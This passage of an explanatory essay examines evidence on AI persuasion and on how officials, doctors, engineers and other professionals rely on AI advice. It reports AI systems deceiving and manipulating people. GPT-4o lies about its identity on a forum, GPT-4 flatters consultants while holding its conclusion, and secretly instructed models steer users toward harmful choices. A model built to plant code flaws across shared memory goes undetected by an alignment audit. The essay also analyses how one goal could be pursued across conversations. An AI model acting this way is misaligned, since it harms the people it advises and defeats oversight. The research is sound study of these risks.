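Kalla, one of the three researchers who had compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Kalla preregistered the experiment, recording his plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

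Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, the openly persuasive conversation shifted participants' views by about 9 points, which is close to what other researchers have measured. So these participants weren't unusually hard to persuade once they were arguing with an AI. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

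The hidden effect is so small that it could be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.12. Adjusting for participants' earlier opinions would narrow that range, and dropout would widen it. But even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

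The open conversation's effect may also look larger because of timing, if participants gave their opinions soon after it. If that effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiments, it would shrink from 0.36 to between 0.13 and 0.15 after a month, still about four times the hidden effect. If it faded as the AI's effect did in the contest with the debaters, it would fall to about 0.05 after five to ten months. A hidden persuader, however, could keep trying to persuade someone for as long as they used the chatbot.

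What the small average means depends mostly on how often the policy came up. If only one participant in ten ever mentioned it, and nobody else's opinion changed, an average of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who mentioned it, nearly as large as the effect of the open conversation. If everyone mentioned it every week, 0.034 would be the combined result of eight or more attempts on each person, and hidden persuasion would be weak.

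The difference hardly matters for public opinion, since the average is the same in both cases, but it matters a great deal for the health official, who brings up laboratories and stockpiles herself. If hidden arguments work well on the few people who raise a subject, they could work well on her even though Kalla's average is small.

Hidden arguments may be weaker even then. The AI that beat the debaters relied on large numbers of claims, and a chatbot asked for help with a tax form can't make dozens of claims about economic policy without revealing that it is trying to persuade. But an official who asks for a full comparison of two policies expects a long list of claims, so a slanted answer could be long and still go unnoticed.

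### One point across 100 million people

Even a one-point effect could matter across the audience of a large chatbot. If hidden persuasion had the same effect on all of a chatbot's 100 million users, a million more people would be on its side of a yes-or-no question.

With the rough margin of error above, that figure could be anything from zero to about 3.5 million. Kalla's chatbot also argued against whatever each person already thought, so it pushed some people one way and some the other. A chatbot promoting a single policy could convert only the people who opposed the policy. If that were 40 million of the 100 million users, a one-point effect would win over 400,000 of them.

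The effect might not hold with 100 million users either. A journalist or an employee would be more likely to notice the slant, and the experiments with warnings suggest that people resist a slant more once they know about it. On the other hand, people who changed their minds might persuade their friends. An experiment in which each person uses the chatbot alone can't measure either possibility.

A million converts could still decide a close vote. If one per cent of voters switch sides, the margin changes by two points, enough to reverse a referendum split 50.5 to 49.5 but not one split 52 to 48. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on AI persuasion research, puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice, and adds that such small shifts can matter a great deal in close races. Hidden persuasion may therefore be about as powerful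 as advertising, though votes are usually harder to change than opinions on a single policy.

A one-point shift in opinion on an economic policy seems unlikely to contribute much to a catastrophe. The worry would be greater if a model influenced users in the same direction on many related subjects, which depends on whether it can pursue one goal across separate conversations.

### Advice that people ask for

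Kalla's result is about opinions, but people can act on a chatbot's advice without changing their opinions. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment with about 4,000 Americans. One group was told the recent inflation rate, another talked with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving, a third got both, and a fourth got neither.

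People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But after the conversation, they were about as uncertain about inflation as before, explained it in much the same way, and understood economic concepts about as well. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may know what will happen without knowing how to respond.

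The health official may be in the same position. She might already believe that another outbreak is likely and only want to know what to buy. A survey of her beliefs before and after the chat would show no change, even if the chatbot's advice had determined how the ministry spent its money. The petition experiments showed a similar gap between opinions and actions.

The spending experiment isn't quite ordinary use, because the researchers assigned people to the conversation. But participants asked about their own budgets, as they might have done at home, and the AI tended to give different people the same advice. If millions of households cut back in the same month on a chatbot's advice, shops' sales would fall noticeably, even though no single family had done anything unwise.

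Kalla's experiment also doesn't cover subjects on which people have no opinion. His chatbot argued against people's prior views, so they had a position they could defend. An official who has never thought about outbreak surveillance has no such position, and she might adopt the first clear recommendation she reads. This is a guess, but many government decisions are made by people who had no opinion on the matter a week earlier.

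The result also can't show what a more capable model would achieve. It might be better at steering a conversation towards its subject, or at arguing without seeming to, but it still couldn't make people care about a policy that bores them. The effect may grow quickly with better models if it was small mainly because the model lacked subtlety, but it will grow only slowly if the main reason was lack of opportunity.

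Most chatbots have no instructions to argue secretly for anything. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models told to argue for a side with models that only gave information. Telling a model to take a side sharply increased its influence. The informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the results were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This is reassuring about models that lean one way by accident, but it seems to conflict with the experiment in which people's views moved towards feminism after they talked to a model with no position to defend. The subjects and models were different, so both results may be right.

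### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of political campaigns that used AI to start text conversations with voters before the November midterm elections for Congress. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them although he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local support.

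In the campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every million voters targeted, that is 17,000 replies and between 1,700 and 3,400 conversations of at least an hour. The response rate was even lower in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, which was not a midterm contest. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, offering a virtual assistant to answer their questions. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%.

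Suppose the chatbot changed the vote of one in ten people who replied, which would be remarkable for any campaign method. At a reply rate of 1.7%, it would gain 1,700 votes for every million people targeted, or 0.17%. That could be valuable to a campaign in a very close race, but it would be too small to notice in the overall result.

These rates are poor evidence of how persuasive the AI was, since most of the targeted voters never talked to it. Many voters already ignore campaign texts because they get so many, as Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* explains. Texts were a weak way to raise turnout even before AI, as Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports.

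Using an AI could help or hurt a campaign's outreach. A founder quoted by Campaigns & Elections says that some people are more likely to reply, and talk for longer, when they know they are texting an AI. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and he sells the product. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), by contrast, asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, and found a penalty for using AI as well as one for trying to persuade. To find out which effect is larger in practice, a campaign would have to send human and AI texts to randomly chosen voters and compare the results.

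### An inference from the polls

Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the election results. By his account, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the advertisements had changed minds, he argues, Republicans should have outperformed their polls because of a late swing that the polls partly missed. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that the campaigns themselves acknowledged the advertisements weren't very effective.

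Nobody knows what would have happened without the advertisements. Suppose they gained Republicans one point at the last minute, while pollsters reached too few Democrats and so understated the party's lead by five. The polls would still have underestimated Democrats by four points, which could also have happened if the advertisements had done nothing. Polls can also miss for other reasons, such as unexpected turnout, and any of these could easily hide a one-point effect. If an advertisement changed minds in September, the October polls would already include the people it had persuaded, so it would not create a gap between those polls and the result.

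Advertisements aren't conversations either. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and that the advantage for GPT-4.5 was 52%. But this explains only part of the gap between the effects measured in experiments and those measured in elections. GPT-4o's 41% advantage amounted to 2.9 points, which implies that the written message alone moved people by about 7 points, far more than political advertising seems to. Participants had agreed to read the message, whereas voters can look away from an advertisement.

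The polls make it unlikely that AI advertisements produced an enormous swing, but we can't learn much from them about smaller effects or about chatbots. Someone could use the same polls, and the same reasoning as Tadepalli, to argue that AI conversations work. Parsi is a Democrat, and the group behind the Wisconsin texts had previously backed Democratic-aligned judges in Pennsylvania. If AI texting worked and was mostly a Democratic tactic, we would expect a surprise in favour of Democrats, like the four-point one that occurred. This explanation is not credible, because so few voters replied.

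His evidence on foreign propaganda is more direct because it measures whether anyone paid attention. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models described five of them. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations date from 2024 or earlier and used weaker models, but their problem was getting an audience, which better writing wouldn't necessarily have solved.

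### How much to trust impressions of the real world

In October 2026, before Kalla released his results, the research organisation Forethought published Linch's estimate that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between the median person's and the median professional's. Linch is moderately uncertain about this estimate. His scale has two higher levels, the best humans and superhuman persuasion.

Linch's estimate is compatible with an AI that beats champion debaters because it covers much more than success in a debate. His definition of persuasion includes capturing attention, building relationships, influencing crowds and inventing ideologies. A system could win nearly every text conversation and still be unimpressive at most of these other skills.

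He also has doubts about the experiments because their settings are contrived, with single sessions, narrow tasks and tiny donations. If AI matched professionals in general, he would expect it to have more reach and visible impact than it does, so he trusts his impression of the world more than their results.

Some of his own evidence suggests that experiments can underestimate how persuasive AI is. Raters working for OpenAI compared GPT-4o's arguments with human ones like those on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The model did better than about 78% of the humans. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o on the forum itself, it reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. It also lied about its identity, claiming in different posts to be a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical,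 but thinks this makes it more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would also act unethically.

The Zurich researchers and Kalla both hid what the AI was doing but got very different results, so secrecy can't explain the difference, though the lies might explain some of it. The forum's users had asked for arguments against their views, while Kalla's participants were using a chatbot for other things. The most likely explanation is that an AI has much more influence over people who want to hear about the subject, as an official who asks for advice does.

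How much weight real-world impressions deserve depends on whether anyone would notice successful persuasion. Suppose strong and weak AI persuasion are equally likely. If strong persuasion would leave visible signs in election campaigns 80% of the time and weak persuasion 20% of the time, seeing no signs should cut the probability of strong persuasion from 50% to 20%. Private advice leaves far fewer signs. If strong influence would become visible 10% of the time and weak influence 5%, seeing no signs should lower the probability only from 50% to about 49%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Linch's impression is better evidence about propaganda than about a minister who asked a chatbot what to do and told nobody.

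## What happens when officials, engineers and other professionals take AI advice

Findings about persuasion may not apply to advice, because a minister who asks a chatbot what to do may have no opinion for it to change. For example, she might argue with it about immigration but accept its estimate of how many hospital beds an outbreak will require.

An official choosing how many vaccines to buy might also like the advice and ignore it, as people did in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. Those participants were dividing a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and no adviser could know better than they did how much they wanted to keep. The official mainly needs facts, so she has more reason to follow the advice.

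Researchers can measure reliance on advice by how far people move from their first answer. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast about a municipal task, saw numerical advice and then forecast again. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first judgement only about a third of the weight:

final forecast ≈ ⅓ × first forecast + ⅔ × average of the two recommendations, weighted by how much the person relied on each

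If the official first expected to need 300 beds and both systems said 600, she would end up at about 500.

Such heavy reliance would make sense if people could tell good advisers from bad ones. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggest that they can, but only if someone tells them the right answers. Participants answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively.

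People relied heavily on the adviser from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Many of the participants were students, and the questions were ones people tend to get wrong, so professionals working in their own field might do better. But officials rarely get feedback as quickly as the participants did.

### What ministers have said, and what the records show

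Some powerful people have described their own use of chatbots. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a 2026 investigation by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, covers Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on planned pension legislation and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording", but he didn't name the tool.

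Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He said he dictates loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the reply and tries again, usually four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom-of-information law, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* of the investigation, the chancellery had not answered a request from January.

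Wildberger and his ministry may both be telling the truth, if the ministry counts only AI use on official systems or for official documents. The official record would then leave out the use that matters most, because a minister who structures his thoughts with AI at home brings those thoughts to work.

Britain has released slightly more. The magazine New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle had asked ChatGPT as technology secretary, including which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government then refused requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

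Use by staff is easier to document. In summer 2025 more than 6,000 people were using Redbox, the British government's own chatbot, and sent it about 30,000 messages a week, or roughly five each. By October the government was winding it down, partly because commercial alternatives had become available. Public registers list such tools but don't record what officials asked or what they did with the answers.

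### Why use is not influence

None of these cases shows that a chatbot changed a decision, because none comes with good evidence that the decision would otherwise have been different. Merz's pension bill comes closest to being testable. If his office had kept the tool's output and the drafts from before and after, anyone could check whether the suggested wording had entered the bill.

A match between a decision and a chatbot's answer is not proof that the decision came from the chatbot. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that included high rates on very poor countries. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the rates, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula, along with warnings about its risks, when asked how to "solve" trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch says the administration seems to have taken its tariffs from a chatbot, but calls the example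 "admittedly unprovable". The formula is simple enough that officials could have arrived at it themselves.

In one medical study, doctors often made the same mistake as an AI without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. The AI ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When a suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. But if the figures are right, blaming the AI for every matching error in the consultations where doctors could see its suggestions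 would overstate its influence more than threefold.

### Doctors with a mistaken adviser

Doctors provide some of the best evidence on how professionals rely on AI, because researchers can give them cases with known answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after reading an AI's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

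The doctors were fairly good at rejecting bad advice unless the citations seemed to support it. When a doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and some doctors may have seen support in a citation because they had already begun to agree with the AI. But the result is troubling for a ministry, where the usual advice is to check a chatbot's sources, because a doctor who checked the sources and misread them could be worse off than one who trusted her first answer.

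Training doctors in the weaknesses of AI doesn't fully protect them either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. For six invented cases, half of the doctors could consult ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

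Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with ordinary AI advice and 73.3% when the advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases. If the second group matched the first on the three cases without errors, it averaged about 62% on the other three. No group worked without AI, so part of that gap could come from the lack of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A separate simulation with 223 health professionals did have a baseline without AI, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy to well below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

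A good track record seems to make matters worse. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Rushing imagined something similar for his politician, whose AI had been right before. However, the suggestions in the experiment were wrong far more often than a real system's would be, and mistakes could not harm patients.

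Sceptics can also find support in Sánchez's review. In one experiment, the same bad advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI, which fits the view that a flawed AI is one more flawed adviser. In another, access to GPT-4 made little difference to doctors' scores on difficult cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers didn't measure why access didn't help more.

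Doctors at work may be even more independent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But nobody planted errors in that output, so the trial provides little evidence about how these doctors would have handled bad advice.

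### Code, business cases and benefit claims

Engineers have an advantage over doctors and officials because they can run a chatbot's code and see at once whether it works, but running it doesn't show them whether it is secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but nobody produced a fully secure program with or without it. The developers knew the researchers would assess security, yet many didn't realise their finished code was insecure.

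Flaws that developers also left in without Copilot can't be blamed on it. But *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites an older experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Better models may have changed this. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), programs that AI agents wrote under a programmer's direction failed less often than the standard human-written versions. They had fewer memory errors, a common source of security holes, though they were more likely to get stuck in endless loops.

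Expertise may not protect professionals from bad AI advice. Among developers using Google's Gemini in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), those who reported experience in security tended to write less secure code. The researchers suggest that confidence may have made them less careful. *From Preventive to Reactive*, which draws on interviews and coding sessions with 15 engineers, reports that assistants seem to lead engineers to think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. In that case, nobody would consider security until the review, when the reviewer may be tired.

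Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how GPT-4 responded when 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group checked its advice as many people would, by asking it to justify itself. The consultants were analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment. When they questioned the model's analysis, it produced more statistics in favour of its original conclusion. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept to its conclusion. As the questioning continued, it used a wider range of rhetoric.

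The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, so the pattern doesn't come from a few odd exchanges. But the pattern is in GPT-4's replies, and Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in. Newer models may also behave differently. One remedy Walsh describes, checking facts outside the chat, makes sense for any model, because a model that has made a mistake is an unreliable source of information about it.

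Professionals' opinions of AI assistance aren't a reliable guide to its effects. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI system with Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. It suggested points to investigate and drafted questions for claimants and employers, which the officials could edit. Officials who used the system rated it highly, and their work was better than the work in historical records. But officials in the same trial who didn't use AI did equally good work just as quickly.

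The system may also have made different officials' work more alike. This would be fairer to claimants if the system's questions were good. But if it regularly left out an important question, many officials would probably leave it out too, and these correlated errors could harm claimants.

### Advice with a hidden aim

The mistakes in these experiments were accidental or planted at particular points, but an AI with a goal could choose which mistakes to encourage. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 ordinary people, who considered either invented purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or invented emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants discussed the options with a version of GPT-4o instructed to help them, and others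 with a version secretly instructed to steer them towards a particular harmful option.

When making decisions about purchases, participants switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with the manipulative versions, and 28% or 36% of the time with the helpful version (the paper gives both figures). For emotional problems, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative versions and 13% with the helpful one. Giving the model a list of established psychological tactics made little difference, so the secret aim was enough to produce the effect. At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative version still described it as helpful.

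The products were imaginary and unbranded, so participants couldn't look up a review or ask a friend who owned one. They also had nothing to lose. A professional with real sources and a reputation to protect should be harder to steer. However, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cites a 2024 paper by Benton and colleagues as showing that language models can sabotage business decisions.

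### How a skewed summary could reach a budget

A large organisation has more defences against bad advice than one person with a chatbot, because several people read a document before anyone spends money. Suppose an analyst in the health ministry has two days to summarise twelve evaluations of surveillance laboratories. Eight found that the laboratories detected outbreaks weeks earlier. Four found no benefit, all of them in countries that had stopped paying the laboratory staff after a year. The analyst pastes in the reports, and the chatbot writes that the evidence is mixed, since several evaluations found earlier detection but others found no benefit. This summary is accurate, but it doesn't mention that staff pay had stopped wherever the evaluations found no benefit.

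| Stage | What the document now says | Who could catch the error | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Evidence on laboratories is mixed | The analyst | That the results were eight to four, and why the four failed |
| Memo | Laboratories are unproven, while stockpiles are reliable | The analyst's manager | Which judgements came from the chatbot, and what the reports found |
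| Committee paper | Fund the stockpile and review laboratories later | A member who knows the subject, or the treasury | That "unproven" rests on one AI summary |
| Budget | £200 million for vaccines and nothing for laboratories | The minister or parliament | That a strong case for laboratories existed |

The analyst has the best chance of noticing what the summary omits because he has all twelve reports, but reading them properly is the work he was trying to avoid. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that people rely on AI more when its output is hard to check. Fact-checking the summary won't help him because it contains no false statement, and people find it hard to notice omissions when a machine has already directed their attention elsewhere. In a small study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers detected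 a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when they worked with an AI that had missed them.

The skew might have come from the analyst's question. Some official guidance recommends giving a chatbot context, such as which minister the briefing is for. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to help two German politicians' offices prepare for a hearing on AI regulation. The model's answer for the centre-left office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and its answer for the centre-right office was that the evidence favoured caution. It gave both answers with medium confidence. The two requests also included different worries, so the politicians' names may not have caused the reversal. Similar changes to other prompts sometimes did not reverse the answer.

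In another test, AlgorithmWatch changed only the name of an argument's source. A model rated an argument for nuclear power 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a Swiss economic institute, and 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation that usually opposes nuclear power. Many people would do the opposite and take the argument more seriously from a source arguing against its usual position. An analyst who didn't know about this quirk would have no reason to check for it.

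The manager sees a tidy, reasonable-sounding memo but not the reports. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines by Helming and Marsh that AlgorithmWatch published after its investigation, proposes a remedy. In its example, an official lists the main interests and trade-offs before opening the chatbot, then records afterwards what changed and why. If the health analyst had first listed laboratories as a strong option and then called them unproven in his memo, his manager could ask what had changed his mind. Without a record, the manager can judge only whether the memo sounds reasonable.

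Agreement between ministries can mislead the committee. If the treasury's analyst and another ministry's analyst ask the same chatbot about the same reports, both ministries will call the evidence mixed without having consulted each other. Helming and Marsh advise officials to treat this similarity as shared influence, not consensus. But committee members can do that only if both memos disclose where the word "mixed" came from.

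Extra readers therefore add little protection unless they get more information. Suppose the analyst has a 30% chance of noticing the error, and each of the three later stages has a 5% chance because people there see only the document they receive. The error would then reach the budget about 60% of the time. If a one-page table of the twelve results were attached to the memo and raised the chance at each later stage to 30%, the error would reach the budget about 24% of the time.

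After the budget passes, the ministry may never learn that it made a mistake. Nobody will miss the laboratories unless there is an outbreak, and even then the vaccines will be useful and few people will ask how much sooner a laboratory would have detected it. The analyst will go on trusting his chatbot, like the participants who never saw the right answers.

Helming and Marsh also suggest that officials repeat a question with a different stated audience or concern, as developers could do in their own tests. This would catch a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear, but not one that favoured stockpiles regardless of who asked. The manager might even take its consistent answer as a sign that the answer was sound. To find that bias, someone would have to consult a different source or read the twelve reports.

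## Whether one goal could be pursued across separate conversations

A chatbot could favour stockpiles no matter who asks because it has a goal or because of a quirk in its training data, and its answers could be exactly the same in either case. Whether a goal would be more dangerous than a quirk depends on what the chatbot could achieve when each conversation is isolated from the others.

Chat is poorly suited to pursuing one goal across separate conversations. A conversation usually starts without any information from other people's conversations. Even a product that remembers a user's earlier chats doesn't normally give the model access to what someone else, such as the treasury's analyst, asked yesterday. The user picks the subject and rarely reports what happened afterward. The health official, for example, has no reason to come back and say how the committee voted.

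Copies of a model don't have to agree on an aim, which gives them one advantage over a team of lobbyists. They all run on the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. If training has left the model favouring one vaccine maker, it can favour that company in a thousand conversations at once without any communication between them.

### Three kinds of consistency

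A model could favour the company in three ways. It could have a uniform lean, giving everyone a slightly better account of stockpiles than the evidence supports. It could have a shared goal, giving people different advice that serves the same end. For example, it could recommend a stockpile to the health official, suggest to a civil servant tender rules that only this company can meet, and tell an engineer at a rival firm that a sound production method is too risky. Or it could have a coordinated plan, in which what happens in one conversation affects what the model does in another. It might lead an analyst to describe laboratories as unproven, then assure the minister that the analyst's memo is right.

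| | Memory | Information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform lean | None | None about the listener | None beyond giving ordinary advice |
| Shared goal | None between conversations | Who is asking and what their decision affects | Working out which advice helps the company in each case |
| Coordinated plan | A record of earlier conversations, or a substitute for one | What people did after their conversations | Planning over weeks and changing the plan when a step fails |

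A bias is easiest to find when it is the same in every conversation, because a tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers. A goal pursued across different conversations is harder to find, because the model's behavior can look inconsistent. For example, a model might serve one goal by advising an official on a budget, a civil servant on procurement law and an engineer on chemistry. A tester would see the connection only by asking who benefits from the advice.

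Some goals need no coordination because every contribution helps. For example, each extra order benefits the vaccine maker, whatever other officials decide. Other goals succeed only if several people do different things. Suppose a law will pass only if five people each take the right step, and separate conversations give each of them a 20% chance of doing so. All five would act about once in 3,000 attempts. A model that isn't told which steps failed can't try those people again, as a planner with that information could.

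Information can already pass from one conversation to another in several ways. A chatbot that remembers its user could pursue one plan over months of conversations with a government minister. Users also paste a model's earlier writing into new chats, and a model with web search may read a report that another copy of the model helped to write.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment with this kind of memory. Researchers trained a model to put flaws into code, but only after people had used it in several contexts with the same external memory file. The company's alignment audit, which looks for misbehaviour before release, did not detect the problem. The experiment shows that an audit can miss behaviour that depends on several conversations. It doesn't show how likely such behaviour is to arise by accident,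 because the researchers built it in on purpose.

### The arithmetic of correlated advice

Small influences add up only if they point the same way. Suppose each of a million conversations changes the probability that someone chooses a stockpile by 0.01. The expected total is then

same direction: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 choices

random directions: √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 choices

The second figure is the typical size of the net shift, which could favour either side. Most of the pushes cancel out, but even slight agreement between them makes a difference. If 51% of the conversations push towards stockpiles and 49% push away, the expected net shift is 200 choices.

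Chance can hide the smaller effects. If people were evenly split to begin with, the number choosing stockpiles would typically vary by about 500 by chance. Nobody could detect a shift of 10 or 200 within that variation, but a shift of 10,000 would be obvious to anyone with a comparison group.

Like the one-point shift across a large chatbot's audience, these totals don't show whose choices change. A uniform lean could change a country's spending habits, but it is a very poor way to get one particular order signed by a given day. It has only a 1% chance of changing a particular official's decision. Reaching a 50% chance would take 69 independent attempts, and repeated conversations with the same person aren't independent. Influencing a whole committee doesn't help much either. If nine members are each equally likely to vote either way, and all of them consult the chatbot, the chance of a majority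 for stockpiles rises from 50% to about 52.5%.

Correlation also makes it less useful to consult more advisers. If N advisers are equally accurate and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, together they are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent advisers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of different runs of the same model. Ten such advisers are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and a million would be worth less than 1.5. When ten agents running on the same model traded in a prediction market, they got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% of one agent working alone.

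Giving each copy a different job may not solve the problem. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), about an AI system for managing investments, considers a design in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods. It warns that if they all run on the same language model, the apparent variety could amount to "a single hidden bet". The methods are ordinary calculations that give different results, so the danger is in how the model judges those results.

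Asking another company's model helps less than one might expect. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so by the same formula the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because the same surprising events lead every cautious forecaster to make errors, but Spiro cites a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

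In Spiro's results, all three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. This bias serves no obvious goal, but an official who relied on such a model might overestimate the risk of an outbreak and spend too much on both laboratories and vaccines.

Spiro did not find clear evidence that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch, human forecasts moved towards what the models would predict, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed real influence. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than these models and had less reason than most people to defer to them.

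Even before ChatGPT, people's forecasting errors followed much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors do. The comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests that the models learned these mistakes from people. If so, an official who checks her instinct with a chatbot may mistake a repetition of her own error for independent confirmation.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the theory behind this worry. A shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that uses it, but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. The paper also cites research showing that, for many tasks, several models are equally accurate but disagree about individual cases. So ministries could, in principle, use different models without getting worse advice on average.

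### What models do without instructions

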